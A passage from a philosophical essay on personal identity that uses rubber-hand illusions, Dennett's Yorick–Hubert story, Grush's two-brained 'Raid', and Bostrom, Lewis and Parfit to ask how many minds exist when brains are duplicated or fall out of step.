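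Out-of-time touch is supposed to control for expectation by changing only the timing, but participants can often guess which version is meant to work. In the project that includes *Demand characteristics challenge effects in embodiment and presence* (2022), researchers showed the procedure to people online and asked what they would feel. The online participants' guesses matched the ratings of people who had been through the procedure in virtual reality.

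Sweating at the sight of a hammer is harder to fake, and it is the best reason to think that people aren't just saying what they think the experimenters want to hear. But it doesn't measure the feeling itself. Roel Lesur, Turmo Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *Researching Body Perception*, regard the suggestion critique as answered, but warn that bodily and behavioural measures often disagree with what people report. For example, how far people misjudge the position of their hidden hand is only weakly related to how strongly they feel that the rubber hand is theirs.

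Frisco, Bruno and colleagues (2026), in *Trust me, you are there*, tested the effects of words and touch separately. Misleading information alone shifted where people felt their hand was, before any stroking began. A virtual hand felt like theirs only after the touch illusion, whatever they had heard beforehand. The study concerned hands, and whole bodies may be different. If the result carries over, words can change where people feel they are more easily than which body feels like theirs, and felt location is what matters for Dennett's question.

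Recent experiments have also used methods other than stroking. In the first experiment of *Double body effect induced by integrating proprioceptive-vestibular and visual information* (2025), people wobbled on a half-ball while an avatar, seen as if it were their own body, wobbled identically. They reported a stronger sense of owning the avatar and being where it was, and they sweated more in response to a threat. In the comparison trials, people stood on solid ground and watched an avatar they couldn't control, so some of the extra sweating could have come from the effort of balancing.

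Ueda, Higashihata and colleagues (2026), in *Roles of synchronous visuo-tactile and visuo-motor stimulations in self-location*, used a remote robot to compare how touch and control affect where people feel they are. Volunteers controlled the robot, saw from its viewpoint, and used it to touch their own bodies. Controlling the robot should shift their sense of location towards the robot, and feeling its touch should shift their sense of location back towards their own bodies. Touch seems to have had the stronger effect, on questionnaires and in a pointing task, though the researchers call the study exploratory.

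### Where the volunteers really were

These studies make it very likely that the brain estimates where "I" am from sight, touch and movement, much as it estimates where a cup is, and that this estimate can be wrong. But every volunteer's brain and body stayed in one room, so an animalist, a brain-based theorist and someone who locates people at both their brain and their body would all say that the volunteers never left it.

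The only theory on which the volunteers moved is the crude one that people are wherever they feel they are. The experiments make that theory less plausible, because it implies that Ehrsson's volunteers travelled two metres because of where he moved a rod. On Grush's account, they were only pretending to be at the new location, like Evans's man on the ship, since they knew they would soon take off the display and go home.

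Nor do the studies count anyone. A person who gives both beds a high score is one subject comparing two feelings that she remembers having. Even the heautoscopy patient who felt "as if I were two persons" was a single patient describing it. If there had been two subjects, each would presumably have felt that it was in one place, and neither would have had anything strange to report. (One brain that really runs two bodies in different surroundings is a harder case, which comes later.)

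### Delay

All the illusions depend on timing, and so does controlling a distant body. Dennett's narrator complains that he is "virtually unable to track a moving object" whenever his brain and body are more than a few miles apart, because the signals arrive late.

How much sensory delay people can tolerate depends on the task. In a 2009 rubber-hand experiment, Sotaro Shimada and colleagues found that the illusion persisted when people saw a stroke up to about 300 milliseconds after feeling it, and weakened at longer delays. Steering a cursor is more sensitive to delay. In a 1993 experiment by Scott MacKenzie and Colin Ware, people took 64 per cent longer to move a cursor to targets on a screen when it lagged by 225 milliseconds, and they made roughly three times as many errors. Speech is disrupted most when people hear their own voice about 200 milliseconds late.

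The sense that an action is one's own also has a threshold. Nicolas Franck and colleagues (2001) hid people's hands and showed them a computer image of a hand copying their movements after a delay. Healthy volunteers generally accepted the movement as theirs until the delay reached roughly 150 milliseconds. This may measure when people notice a lag rather than when they disown an action, since people who hear their own voice echo on the phone still know it is theirs. People can also control an action without sensing that they do. Kannape and Blanke (2012) describe experiments in which the image of a movement veered to one side. People corrected their hands to hit the target anyway, often without knowing it.

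In September 2001 the surgeon Jacques Marescaux worked within these limits across an ocean. From a console in New York, he used robotic arms to remove the gallbladder of a woman in Strasbourg. He saw the result of each hand movement about 155 milliseconds later. Light needs only about 41 milliseconds to travel the 6,200 km to Strasbourg and back, so most of the lag came from the cable and the equipment, chiefly the handling of the video.

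For Dennett's radio links, assume perfect equipment and count only the distance. Radio waves travel at about 300,000 km per second.

| Distance from brain to body | One way | There and back |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km ("a few miles") | 0.03 ms | 0.07 ms |
| Houston to Tulsa, 700 km | 2.3 ms | 4.7 ms |
| Opposite sides of the Earth, 20,000 km | 67 ms | 133 ms |
| Earth to Moon, 384,000 km | 1,280 ms | 2,560 ms |

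An ordinary brain already works with longer delays than those in the top two rows. A touch on the hand takes about 20 milliseconds to reach the cortex, and a touch on the foot nearly twice that. The eyes start to follow a moving object about 100 milliseconds after it starts to move. At 10 km the radio adds less than a thousandth of that 100 milliseconds, so the narrator's trouble beyond a few miles is fiction. Fast nerves carry signals at around 60 metres per second, so the delay from Tulsa equals that of about 14 centimetres of extra nerve, and the Houston surgeons' "mere stretching of the nerves" is a fair description.

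The delay between Houston and Tulsa might cause one small problem. A brainstem reflex turns the eyes to cancel head movements, and it takes only about 10 milliseconds, so an extra 4.7 milliseconds is a large addition. During a brisk head turn of 100 degrees per second, his view would slip by about half a degree, roughly the width of the full Moon. He would probably adapt, as people do to new glasses. Sending the signals through a geostationary satellite, 36,000 km up, would add about a quarter of a second each way, which is enough to ruin his curve balls and disrupt his conversations.

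On the Moon, the narrator would have this trouble however good the engineering was. If he knocked a cup off a table a metre high, it would land after 1.1 seconds, before his brain in Houston saw it begin to fall. If he began to lean by one degree, and his body toppled like a rigid pole 1.8 metres tall, he would be leaning by about ten degrees when the first correction reached his legs. People can lean only about that far without taking a step, and his step would be late as well. People who operate machines under long delays learn to make a small movement and see the result before making another. The narrator would have to move in the same way, and he would be safer sitting down.

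A man whose brain was in Houston and whose body was on the Moon might still feel that he was on the Moon. Sights and touches from his body would both reach his brain 1.3 seconds late, so they would still match each other, but he would see and feel his movements about two and a half seconds after he commanded them. If touch affects where people feel they are more than control does, as Ueda and colleagues' experiment suggests, he would feel that he was on the Moon in a body that was slow to respond.

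## Two brains in step, running one body

After Dennett's narrator wakes up with a new body, which he names Fortinbras, he goes back to the lab to visit his brain, Yorick. He turns off its output transmitter, as he did on his first visit, but this time he doesn't faint or notice any change.

The project director explains why. Before the first operation, the team had built a computer duplicate of his brain, a giant program called Hubert that reproduced the brain's information processing and ran at the same speed. Before risking sending him to Tulsa, they ran Yorick and Hubert side by side. Both received every signal from the body, but Yorick's output controlled it. The team compared the two outputs, which for weeks were identical and simultaneous. After the links to Tulsa broke, the team kept giving Hubert the same input as Yorick, so the program went through its own version of the sedation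 and the Brahms.

Hubert now controls Fortinbras. A master switch has two positions, B for the brain and H for Hubert, and is set to H. The narrator moves it to B, turns off Yorick's transmitter again, and this time begins to faint. Once he has recovered, he flips the master switch back and forth and notices nothing except the click. He can begin a sentence under Yorick's control and finish it under Hubert's without a pause.

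Two brains are in step when they pass through matching states at the same time because they get the same input. The team's checks are good evidence that Yorick and Hubert are in step, but the narrator admits that they don't prove it, since different inner workings could produce the same output. His own test with the switch adds almost no evidence, because Hubert produces whatever Fortinbras says while the switch is at H, and Hubert's output matches Yorick's. Fortinbras would report that nothing had changed even if Hubert had no experiences.

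The narrator talks as if he were one person who now has a spare brain. If Searle is right that a computer can't have a mind, there is one subject, but it is always Yorick's, and it wrongly thinks it is moving the body whenever the switch is at H. If a computer can have a mind, there may be two subjects, each sure that it is the only one.

The narrator worries that someone might unplug the spare brain and connect it to another body. "Then (if not before) there would be two people", he says, and he can't decide which of them he would be. Yorick has the older claim, but if Hubert had been running Fortinbras for years, with Yorick as the spare, Hubert would have something like squatter's rights. The narrator's strongest intuition is that he would survive as long as either brain-body pair did. He leaves open how many people there are before anyone unplugs the spare.

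### Raid

Grush avoids the question of whether computers have minds by using two living brains. A cloning process produces two identical babies, and surgeons remove both brains at birth. They then link both brains to one of the bodies and send a copy of every signal from its senses to each brain.

A body with two brains needs an output rule, which decides what the body does when both brains send it commands. Grush uses an AND gate, so a command reaches the muscles only if both brains send it. While the brains are in step, Dennett's switch or any other sensible rule would produce the same behaviour. Grush prefers the AND gate because it makes each brain responsible for what the body does. If either brain hadn't sent the command, the body wouldn't have moved. With Dennett's switch, the spare brain's commands have no effect.

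He calls the subject Raid, after a way of setting up two hard drives so that they hold the same data. Two one-terabyte drives set up like this act as a single one-terabyte drive that keeps working if either one fails.

Raid grows up thinking that she is an ordinary person with an ordinary brain. Suppose she then learns that two brains are running her body in step. If there are two subjects, the other one is enjoying the same cup of hot chocolate exactly as much as she is and is just as puzzled about her. She can't communicate with this other subject, because whenever she asks it a question, it asks the same question, and the only answer either of them gets is her own. Other people's minds are also hard to know, but other people can at least reply. Grush writes that in Raid's case "intimacy has become infinite, and accessibility is undefined".

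So Raid can't find out by introspection how many subjects there are, and she needs a theory to settle it. Someone who holds a brain-based view will probably say there are two, one for each brain. Grush points out that they could also say she is one subject with a lot of spare brain tissue. Ordinary brains have many redundant circuits, and patients usually remain functioning subjects when doctors anaesthetise one hemisphere before brain surgery, but nobody concludes from this that each of us is several people.

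But the redundant parts of an ordinary brain exchange signals constantly, and Raid's two brains exchange none. If that difference matters, ordinary redundancy gives us little reason to count Raid as one.

People who think that a mind consists of a brain, a body and perhaps its surroundings have a harder time counting the minds here. Grush asks how many knives there are if one handle has two blades. Calling a Swiss Army knife one knife treats the handle as more important than the blades. Likewise, counting Raid as one subject gives priority to the body, and counting two gives priority to the brains. People who hold this view and give priority to neither seem to be left with one and a half minds, and it isn't clear what that would mean.

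### Pure and dirty theories

Grush's soda machine with two chips in parallel is still one machine, which might seem to give functionalists an easy answer. But he also describes two machines, one in the lounge and one in the mail room, whose chips are always in the same state. By coincidence, whenever someone buys a drink from one, someone else buys the same drink from the other with the same coins. They are still two machines because things go in and come out in different places, through separate coin slots and bins.

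He makes the same point with paperweights. A one-kilogram lump of iron is one paperweight, even though you could saw it in half and use each half as a paperweight. If you weld two paperweights together, you have one. Just because something could be divided into two working systems doesn't mean it is already two systems.

He calls a theory pure if it ignores the physical basis when it counts minds. A pure functionalist counts by interface, meaning the body through which signals enter and leave. On this view, Raid is one subject because she has one body. A pure content-based theorist counts by content, and would say there is one self because both brains produce the same story about the same body and the same cup of chocolate. A dirty theory, whether functionalist or content-based, also counts by the physical basis. A dirty functionalist says there are two soda machines sharing a slot and a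 bin, two paperweights in one lump of iron, and two subjects sharing Raid's body.

Grush thinks that most functionalists and content-based theorists have been dirty without noticing. They assume one mind per brain or computer, which follows from a brain-based view but not from their own. A functionalist who counts minds by counting brains has conceded a lot to the brain-based view. Grush advises both groups to stay pure and accept that two brains can support one mind.

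The comparison with spare hardware doesn't quite fit his own output rule, though. A mirrored drive keeps working if one disk fails, but if one of Raid's brains died, the AND gate would block every command from the other and the body would collapse. This makes him more fragile than he would be with one brain. For either brain to be a spare, Raid would need a rule that lets through commands from either one, or a switch like Dennett's.

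A more serious worry is that soda machines and paperweights are things we count for our own purposes. We count slots because we want to buy drinks, and the number of chips doesn't matter for that. When Raid stubs her toe, the question is how much pain there is, and it isn't obvious that one toe means one pain. Grush's examples show that a functionalist can consistently say that Raid is one subject, but they don't show that this is true.

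### Bostrom's case for two streams

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, considers how many pains or other experiences there are and sets aside how many persons there are. Suppose two brains are in exactly the same conscious state. Duplication is the claim that there are then two streams of experience, exactly alike, and Unification is the claim that there is only one.

A physicalist might call this a dispute about words, since everyone agrees that two lumps of matter are doing the same thing. Bostrom replies that the answer affects what we should do. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain to the world, so it seems to do no harm. Torturing a person would also do no harm if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed elsewhere.

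Such copies may well exist. Cosmological data suggest that the universe is probably infinite, and random processes have a tiny chance of producing any given brain state in any large region of space. In an infinite universe, every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere, whatever we do. If Unification is true, nobody can ever cause any pain or pleasure, because all of it exists already. Bostrom thinks we should reject Unification for this reason.

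The answer also affects what we can know. Astronomers have measured the radiation left over from the Big Bang at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, a few observers will have faulty instruments and read 3.1. Our reading is still good evidence, because if the true temperature is 2.7, far more observers will read 2.7 than 3.1. But if Unification is true, each possible experience exists only once, however many brains have it. Experiences of reading 3.1 would then be as common as experiences of reading 2.7, and our measurement would not be evidence of the true temperature.

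Bostrom adds that Unification has an odd implication. If it were true, your brain might start producing experiences at 10:32 tonight because it had reached a state no other brain in the universe ever reaches, and stop at 10:34 because it had entered a state some distant brain had already been in.

Bostrom found only one explicit defence of Unification, by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same input. Surgeons swap matching small pieces between the brains, one pair at a time, until all the matter has changed ends. If you began as one of these brains, you did not cross the table at any moment, yet at the end you seem to be on the other side. Zuboff concluded that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there are two streams throughout, one for each working brain, whether we say that the brains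 changed places or that they stayed put and exchanged their matter.

These arguments are strong against the claim that matching experiences are a single experience wherever they occur, but Grush's pure theories don't make that claim. A brain in a distant galaxy has its own body and surroundings, so a pure theory counts it as another subject, like the soda machine in the mail room. A pure theorist can therefore agree with Bostrom about the infinite universe and still say that Raid is one subject.

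Only the argument about copying pain carries over to Raid. Suppose she had started life with one brain, and surgeons connected the second while she had a bad toothache. If Duplication holds here too, the surgeons have created a second toothache. On a pure theory, they have only added a backup brain, and there is still one toothache. It is hard to be sure either way, since there is only one tooth and one person groaning.

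### When one stream becomes two

Bostrom then asks at what point in a copying process the second stream begins. To keep things simple, he assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. His computer simulates both a mind and the world around it, so nothing from outside can make two copies differ. He then divides the computer lengthwise:

1. A current flows along one of the computer's copper wires.
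2. Someone imagines a plane running along the middle of the wire.
3. Someone inserts a thin sheet of insulation where the imaginary plane was.
4. Someone cuts through the insulation and moves the two halves of the wire far apart.

Doing the same to every wire, logic gate and memory cell produces two computers running the same program. If Duplication is true, there are then two streams of experience. Imagining a plane can't have created the second stream, and neither can moving the halves apart, since they were already working independently. So the second stream must have begun when the insulation was added.

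No current was crossing the plane before the insulation was added, so the insulation didn't stop any signals. But it changed what would happen if something blocked the upper half of the wire. Earlier, the current would have gone round the obstacle through the lower half, whereas now each half would respond only to its own input. Bostrom concludes that the number of minds depends partly on what would happen in such circumstances.

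He also describes a computer in which every component is doubled, but the outputs of each pair merge before they reach the next pair. This creates no second mind, because a single logic gate is too simple to have experiences. As the separate stretches get longer, a second stream begins once a separate part could have had experiences on its own. Each of Raid's brains easily meets this condition, because their outputs merge only on the way to the muscles.

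A pure functionalist can accept all this as an account of when one computer becomes two, but still deny that two computers driving one body make two minds. Bostrom's four steps start from Duplication, so they can't prove it. But they provide a principled way to treat Raid and ordinary people differently, which a list of redundant circuits does not. Raid's brains could think different thoughts if they received different input, whereas most of the backup circuits in an ordinary brain couldn't think anything on their own.

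### Fractions of a mind

If engineers insulate only some of the components, only part of the stream exists twice, such as the part that supports vision. A harder case is insulation that runs through the whole computer but leaks at random, so that at any moment each point lets a signal through with some probability. If that probability is one, there is a single computer, and if it is zero, there are two. For probabilities in between, Bostrom asks whether there might be a fractional number of experiences, such as 1.78.

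Bostrom shows that a similar problem arises with only one computer. Suppose each of its components gives the correct output 99 per cent of the time, and by luck they all do so throughout one run. The computer has gone through all the right states, but it is unclear whether it has run the program. It clearly would have if the components were perfectly reliable, and clearly would not have if they had been tossing coins that happened to land the right way, because nothing about the machine would have made the outputs correct. Reliability varies smoothly between these extremes, and Bostrom finds it implausible that a tiny change in it could switch a whole mind on or off. He concludes that the quantity of experience also varies smoothly, so a computer might produce 0.85 of a mind.

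When the quantity of an experience falls, red still looks just as red and pain still hurts just as much. According to Bostrom, there is less pain at 0.3 units than at 1 in the same sense that there is less when one person has a headache than when two people have identical headaches. One could say instead that it is indeterminate whether the experience occurs. Bostrom thinks fractions would in that case be a more precise replacement for our ordinary way of counting minds.

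Bostrom says that fractions are no reason to reject Duplication, because the unreliable computer is a problem even for people who accept Unification. He is right, but fractions may be a reason to reject his other assumption, that running the right program is enough for consciousness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of objections to digital minds, treats his argument as a challenge to that assumption. *The “Slicing Problem” for Computational Theories of Consciousness* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2022) describes a computer whose logic gates run on water. Flipping a switch slices every gate and channel in half, which makes two identical computers without adding any matter, and flipping it back rejoins them. Anyone who can't believe that the switch would double the pain in the computer has to give up either Duplication or the idea that computation is enough for consciousness.

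This difficulty is less serious for living brains, because nobody can slice a neuron lengthwise and get two working neurons. Someone with a brain-based view can therefore count two streams for Raid without accepting that a switch can increase the number of minds.

### Copies with different pasts

Others hold that copies are two subjects from the moment of copying, even if they feel exactly the same, because their physical histories differ. Gambini and Pullin (2025), in *Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism*, consider a teleporter that leaves the original person intact. The original and the copy would have different locations and histories from then on, so they couldn't be the same person. In *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness* (2023), a scanner makes a perfect copy of a man called Bob. The paper describes this as one person becoming two, which it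 considers simpler than saying that there is still one Bob, with two bodies and different thoughts relative to each. *Consciousness, brains and the replica problem* (2007) likewise concludes that an exact replica of a brain, once activated, would have a separate conscious experience.

Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, gives a reason why history might matter. He proposes that a possible subject is a physically continuing process that has to live with the consequences of its own earlier choices. In tests on language models, a copy of a model's current state behaved identically to the original when both received the same random numbers. Rebuilding the state in a new process preserved all its information but didn't continue the original process. If he is right about what a subject is, behaviour can't reveal how many subjects there are. He says the tests provide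 no evidence that the models are conscious.

On this view Yorick and Hubert are clearly different. Yorick was there during the narrator's childhood but Hubert wasn't, so Hubert's memories of it are quasi-memories. Raid's brains are more alike, since they began on the same day and have received the same signals ever since. Their histories differ only in which cells make them up and where they have been floating.

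The brains' different histories may not settle how many people there are. They show that there are two brains, which everyone already accepted. In Grush's comparison with the play *Hamlet*, brain-based theorists think a subject is more like a printed copy, while content-based theorists think it is more like the prince. The copies' histories don't show which view is right. Histories matter more in Bob's case because his copies go on to lead separate lives, so even a pure theory soon counts two people.

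### One murder or two

Grush asks whether there would be one suicide or two if Raid killed herself, and whether someone who murdered her should face one count of murder or two. Pure theories imply one and dirty theories imply two. Most people who hold a brain-based view would also say two. An animalist would say one, since there is only one human organism, with two detached organs.

The theories disagree even more sharply if the killer destroys only the spare, smashing Hubert while Yorick is running Fortinbras. On a pure theory the narrator has lost his backup, but nobody has died. On a dirty theory a person has died, although Fortinbras keeps talking without interruption and even the survivor could not notice the death.

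The narrator is more afraid that someone might cut the spare off from Fortinbras's senses and leave it running. He thinks there would then be two Dennetts, one of them "sadly, miserably disembodied". A pure theorist can agree, but must then accept that switching Hubert off while it is in step harms nobody, whereas unplugging its senses first and switching it off a minute later kills someone. This is odd but consistent, because on a pure theory the unplugging creates the second subject.

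As a precaution, the narrator has the technicians lock up both Yorick's life support and Hubert's power supply, and he carries the only master switch on his belt. Its positions are unmarked, so he never knows which of the two is running his body. He says that if this means he doesn't know who he is, it is a philosophical truth of "underwhelming significance".

The count also affects whether a second brain would be a benefit. Parfit wrote of fission that "Two does not equal zero", and *Replication Ethics* (2017) asks whether two duplicate lives count as one. If they count separately, copying a happy person doubles the number of happy years, and Raid might welcome her second brain as an extra life. If they count as one, as on a pure theory, she gains only protection against accidents, and with an AND gate she doesn't gain even that.

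### Whether anyone could make the copy

Some physicists and philosophers think that all these puzzles rest on an impossible operation. One argument uses the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, under which no process can make an identical copy of an unknown quantum state. Gambini and Pullin hold that consciousness depends on an entangled quantum system in the brain, one whose parts have no separate states. In their view, copying a person exactly would require copying that system, so a teleporter could not produce two of the same person.

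The theorem is secure, but it is relevant only if brains contain such a system, and Gambini and Pullin themselves still look to future observations for evidence of one. Because the theorem rules out only copying, two brains could still be in the same state by coincidence, as with Bostrom's distant duplicates.

Knight (2020), in *Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States*, argues from relativity instead. Suppose that a certain physical state is enough to produce a particular person, Alice, in a particular conscious state. Scientists record that state, destroy the original and recreate it in two places so far apart that no signal can pass between them in time. Random events then make the two copies develop differently. Knight asks which of the two futures Alice experiences:

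- She can't experience neither, because each copy would have been enough to continue her life if the other hadn't existed, and nothing at one place can affect the other in time.
- She can't experience both, because her experience in one place would then depend on events in the other.
- She can't experience just one, because nothing could select it. According to relativity, there isn't even a fact about which copy came first.

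He concludes that nobody can copy a conscious state, and so that no computer program can be conscious.

The argument relies on counting Alice's identity as part of her conscious state, so that two different people can't be in the same one. Anyone who accepts Duplication will reject this and say that there are now two people, each of whom experiences one future and remembers being Alice. Knight anticipates this reply and says that if the physical state doesn't fix who someone is, then copying it doesn't copy that person, as he claimed. But that shows only that a copy of you isn't you, which many of his opponents accept. It doesn't show that the copy would have no experiences. *Reasons, Persons, and Physics* (2021) presents a similar choice: either exact duplicates share one self-consciousness, which conflicts with relativity, or consciousness isn't simply a product of physical processes, unless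 matter itself has some sort of proto-consciousness. It overlooks the possibility that the same kind of physical process, occurring twice, produces two separate experiences of the same kind, like two people's matching headaches.

Knight's contradiction also appears only when the copies develop differently. He allows that while they match, a single Alice would be in two places, which is strange but breaks no physical law. His argument therefore doesn't rule out two brains while they are in step.

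The stories don't need exact duplicates. Dennett's engineers copied the brain's information processing, not the state of every particle. Knight concedes in a footnote that if a person's conscious state depends only on how brain cells act as switches, then a digital computer could reproduce it. *Killing Science Fiction* (2019), an earlier paper with the same thesis as Knight's, acknowledges that it is natural to think that if one arrangement of matter is conscious, another that works the same way should be too. Raid needs only two brains that work alike closely enough to send the same commands. It is unclear how long two real brains could do this, since neurons are noisy and small differences tend to grow.

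## When the two brains fall out of step

The narrator of Dennett's story ends by showing his audience the switch on his belt. He has flipped it every few months, and nothing has ever happened. This time, when he flips it, the other brain takes control of his body and shouts "THANK GOD!"

The new speaker explains that about two weeks earlier the two brains drifted slightly out of step. His commands weren't reaching the body, but he hadn't known this while the brains matched, because the body always did what he had just decided to do. Once they diverged, he heard his own voice say things he didn't mean and watched his hands do things he hadn't intended. The other man scratched their itches, though not the way he would have, and kept him awake by tossing and turning. He couldn't call for help, and the only person who could have let him out didn't know he existed.

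He felt everything that happened to a body but had no control over what it did, and now the narrator is in the same position.

The narrator had made sure that nobody could detach the spare brain, but the two brains drifted apart without anyone touching the equipment.

### How small differences grow

Two brains that were in step diverge when they start to differ. The speaker says his brain was in "a slightly different receptive state" for the input both brains received, and that the difference soon grew.

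Suppose two brains differ by one part in a million and the difference doubles every minute. After ten minutes it has grown about a thousandfold, to 0.1 per cent, and after fifteen it is about 3 per cent. It reaches full size at about twenty minutes, so nearly all the change that anyone could notice comes in the last few minutes. A copy a thousand times more accurate would stay in step only ten minutes longer.

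The doubling time is invented, and steady doubling can't be right for Yorick and Hubert. They stayed in step for well over a year, and at that rate they would have separated within an hour unless the copy was accurate to one part in a billion billion. Most of the small differences between them must have died out. This is plausible because a neuron either fires or doesn't, so a slightly stronger input to one of two matching neurons usually doesn't change whether it fires. The shared senses also bring the brains back into step, since both hear the same doorbell whatever each was thinking about.

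A small difference is more likely to grow when a brain is close to deciding either way. In Grush's example, Raid's two brains run identically until they consider a sixth slice of bacon. One gives in and sends the command to reach for it, and the other resists. Under Grush's output rule, the body moves only if both brains command it, so the arm stays still. The brain that resisted expected this and is calm, but the other is alarmed, so the same sensory input now makes the two brains differ more.

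### What the body does when the brains disagree

Under the AND-gate rule, the brain that resisted notices nothing at first. The other brain panics or is at least puzzled, and tries all sorts of movements, none of which work. The first brain's commands then fail too, because the second is no longer sending matching ones. Soon neither can move the body except by luck.

An AND gate needs the brains to agree almost perfectly. Suppose a movement takes ten commands in a row and the brains' disagreements are independent from one command to the next. If they agree on 99 per cent of commands, the chance of completing the movement is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90 per cent, and it is much lower for longer movements.

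| Commands on which the brains agree | Chance of completing ten commands | Chance of completing a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |

Real disagreements between the two brains would probably come in bursts, so the body might work normally all morning and then collapse, because even staying upright requires a steady supply of commands.

With an OR gate, a command from either brain is enough to cause a movement. Raid's arm takes the bacon, and this time the brain that resisted is surprised, because it sees its arm move without having told it to. (Some split-brain patients have a similar complaint about one hand, as discussed later.) Either brain can start any movement, but neither can prevent one. If one tries to bend the elbow while the other tries to straighten it, both sets of muscles pull and the arm locks.

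Averaging the commands would send the hand halfway to the plate. Averaging works well when the brains share a plan but aim slightly differently. If one aims a centimetre to the left of a cup's handle and the other a centimetre to the right, the hand lands on the handle. It works badly when the plans differ. If Raid is walking towards a tree, and one brain steers left while the other steers right, she walks into it.

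Grush calls the results of OR and averaging "equally dysfunctional". That is fair once the brains have drifted far apart, but early on the rules differ in who notices that something is wrong. With AND, whoever wants to act notices. With OR, whoever doesn't want to act notices, and with averaging, both do. With Dennett's switch, only the passenger notices. The body keeps working normally, which is why nobody else in the story noticed for two weeks.

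Engineers have had to deal with disagreement between machines that are supposed to match. According to Johnson's *Space Shuttle General Purpose Computer (GPC) Case Study*, the shuttle's computers worked in synchronised steps and compared results about 440 times a second. If one missed two synchronisation codes in a row, the others voted it out. The shuttle needed four such computers so that three would remain after one failed, and if another then failed, the two that still agreed could identify it (United Space Alliance, 2007). A fifth computer held separate backup software. On one test flight, according to NASA, computer 2 failed to synchronise. The crew switched it off, and the orbiter handled well on the other three.

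Raid has only two brains, so a disagreement can't show which of them is wrong. A third brain would allow a vote, but the vote would mean less than it does on the shuttle, where the computers all work on the same problem and one that gets a different answer has probably made a mistake. A brain that wants more bacon than the others do isn't malfunctioning. Voting would keep the body working, but the outvoted brain would go on seeing and feeling without any control over the body, whereas a shuttle computer stops when the crew halts it.

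### When the second person begins

By the time the new speaker shouts, there seem to be two people. The second may have begun to exist when the copy was made. Anyone who counts one subject for each brain will say that he had been there as a passenger since Hubert first ran, and that he only lost the illusion of being in control when the two brains diverged.

People who count one subject while the brains are in step have to say when one subject becomes two, and the obvious answer is when the brains first differ. Wiley (2023) comes close to this answer in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*. Wiley treats a person as a type, like a novel, and brains as tokens of that type, like printed copies of the novel. Two brains in exactly the same state are tokens of one type. When their states diverge, they become tokens of two types, and there are two people.

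If any difference between the two brains creates a second person, that person appears far too early. One neuron firing a thousandth of a second late would be enough, and two living brains would never match exactly, even for a moment. If only important differences count, we need to know which ones are important. A different thought surely counts, but it's less clear whether a slightly stronger craving does.

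The narrator and the passenger probably don't become two people by noticing each other. In the story, only the passenger notices, and the narrator learns about him two weeks later. It would be odd if the passenger didn't exist until the narrator heard of him. The passenger's own discovery cannot have created him either, since somebody had to be there to make it.

Grush considers an argument for the earliest date. On this argument, there are plainly two subjects after the quarrel over the bacon, whom he calls Raid-A and Raid-B, so there must have been two before it, who happened to agree about everything. He replies that the conclusion doesn't follow, because a pure content-based theorist, who counts selves by their contents and ignores the hardware, can say that one Raid became two. He compares this to the philosopher Owen Flanagan's account of multiple personality disorder.

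Grush's reply is logically sound, since an embryo that splits into identical twins was one embryo beforehand. But the embryo's cells separate when it splits, whereas nothing in Raid's hardware changes when her brains disagree about the bacon. The pure theorist has to accept that a disagreement about breakfast can bring a new person into existence. Someone who counts brains has to accept that Raid was two people all her life and that neither could have known it.

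### Two people who share a past

David Lewis also thought there were two people all along, but for a different reason. In *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, Lewis (1983) describes a life as made up of person-stages. A stage is a physical object that walks, talks and thinks like a person, but exists only briefly. A person is the longest possible series of stages in which every stage is psychologically continuous with every other. If a life forks, there are two such series, and so two people who share their early stages.

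We can still say there is one person in the room before the fork. *Survival and Identity*, a set of lecture notes on Lewis's original paper, explains that we can count people by whether they are identical at a given time. Two people who share their present stage count as one now and two later.

Grush compares the view that each brain has its own subject to Lewis's, but the two views diverge if the brains never differ. Suppose Raid dies with her brains still in step. Someone who counts brains will say that two people died. Lewis counts two only if the life forked, so it matters when the fork happens. Continuity is causal, and after the copying Hubert's thoughts on Tuesday come from Hubert's on Monday, while Yorick's come from Yorick's. By Lewis's definition, then, the fork seems to happen at the copying, however long the brains stay in step afterwards. The two men share the stages before the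 copying, so two people went to school as Dennett and had every thought in common.

In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit objects to counting one ordinary person as two because of what will happen later, and to the purpose behind this counting. He compares the counting to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945.

Lewis wanted to reconcile two claims: that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, and that identity is what matters. Parfit tests this on a fork, where two men share a stage before their lives divide. That stage is psychologically continuous with the later years of each man, so by the first claim, the second man's later years give the first man what matters in survival. Parfit asks, "isn't this the wrong person?" By the second claim, those years don't give the first man what matters, because they belong to someone else.

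Lewis answers with a case in which one man dies soon after the fork and the other lives for years. He argues that the man who dies early could not have wanted only his own survival, because before the fork one stage does the thinking for both men and can't make a wish for only one of them. The nearest they can come to an ordinary wish to live is "let us survive", which could mean "let at least one of us survive" or "let all of us survive". The first wish comes true for both men, while the second comes true for neither, even though the man who lives on clearly has what he wanted. Lewis concludes that the first is closer to what people ordinarily want. In a Justin Leiber novel that he cites, people have their minds recorded from time to time, and after a fatal accident the latest recording is put into a blank brain in a new body. Anyone who would be fairly satisfied with this has the first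 wish.

The narrator's wishes fit this well. He feels that he would survive as long as either brain kept a body, but he doesn't want both brains to have one. A second Dennett would compete for his wife's affections and share his modest salary, and each would know far too much about the other.

The wish that at least one survives makes sense only while the two men think the same thoughts. In his second week, the passenger would have taken no comfort from knowing that one of the two was giving lectures. The wish also doesn't require two people before the fork, because one person can hope that at least one future person will be continuous with him. Parfit thinks he should hope for something very close to this.

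Baber (2024) offers a way to avoid the double count. There is one person before the fork and there are two afterwards, each of whom "was" that person, but the question of how many there were all along has no answer. On this account, a name such as "Dennett" refers to different people at different times. This keeps the ordinary count on each date, but the account still has to specify when the fork happened.

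### Counts between one and two

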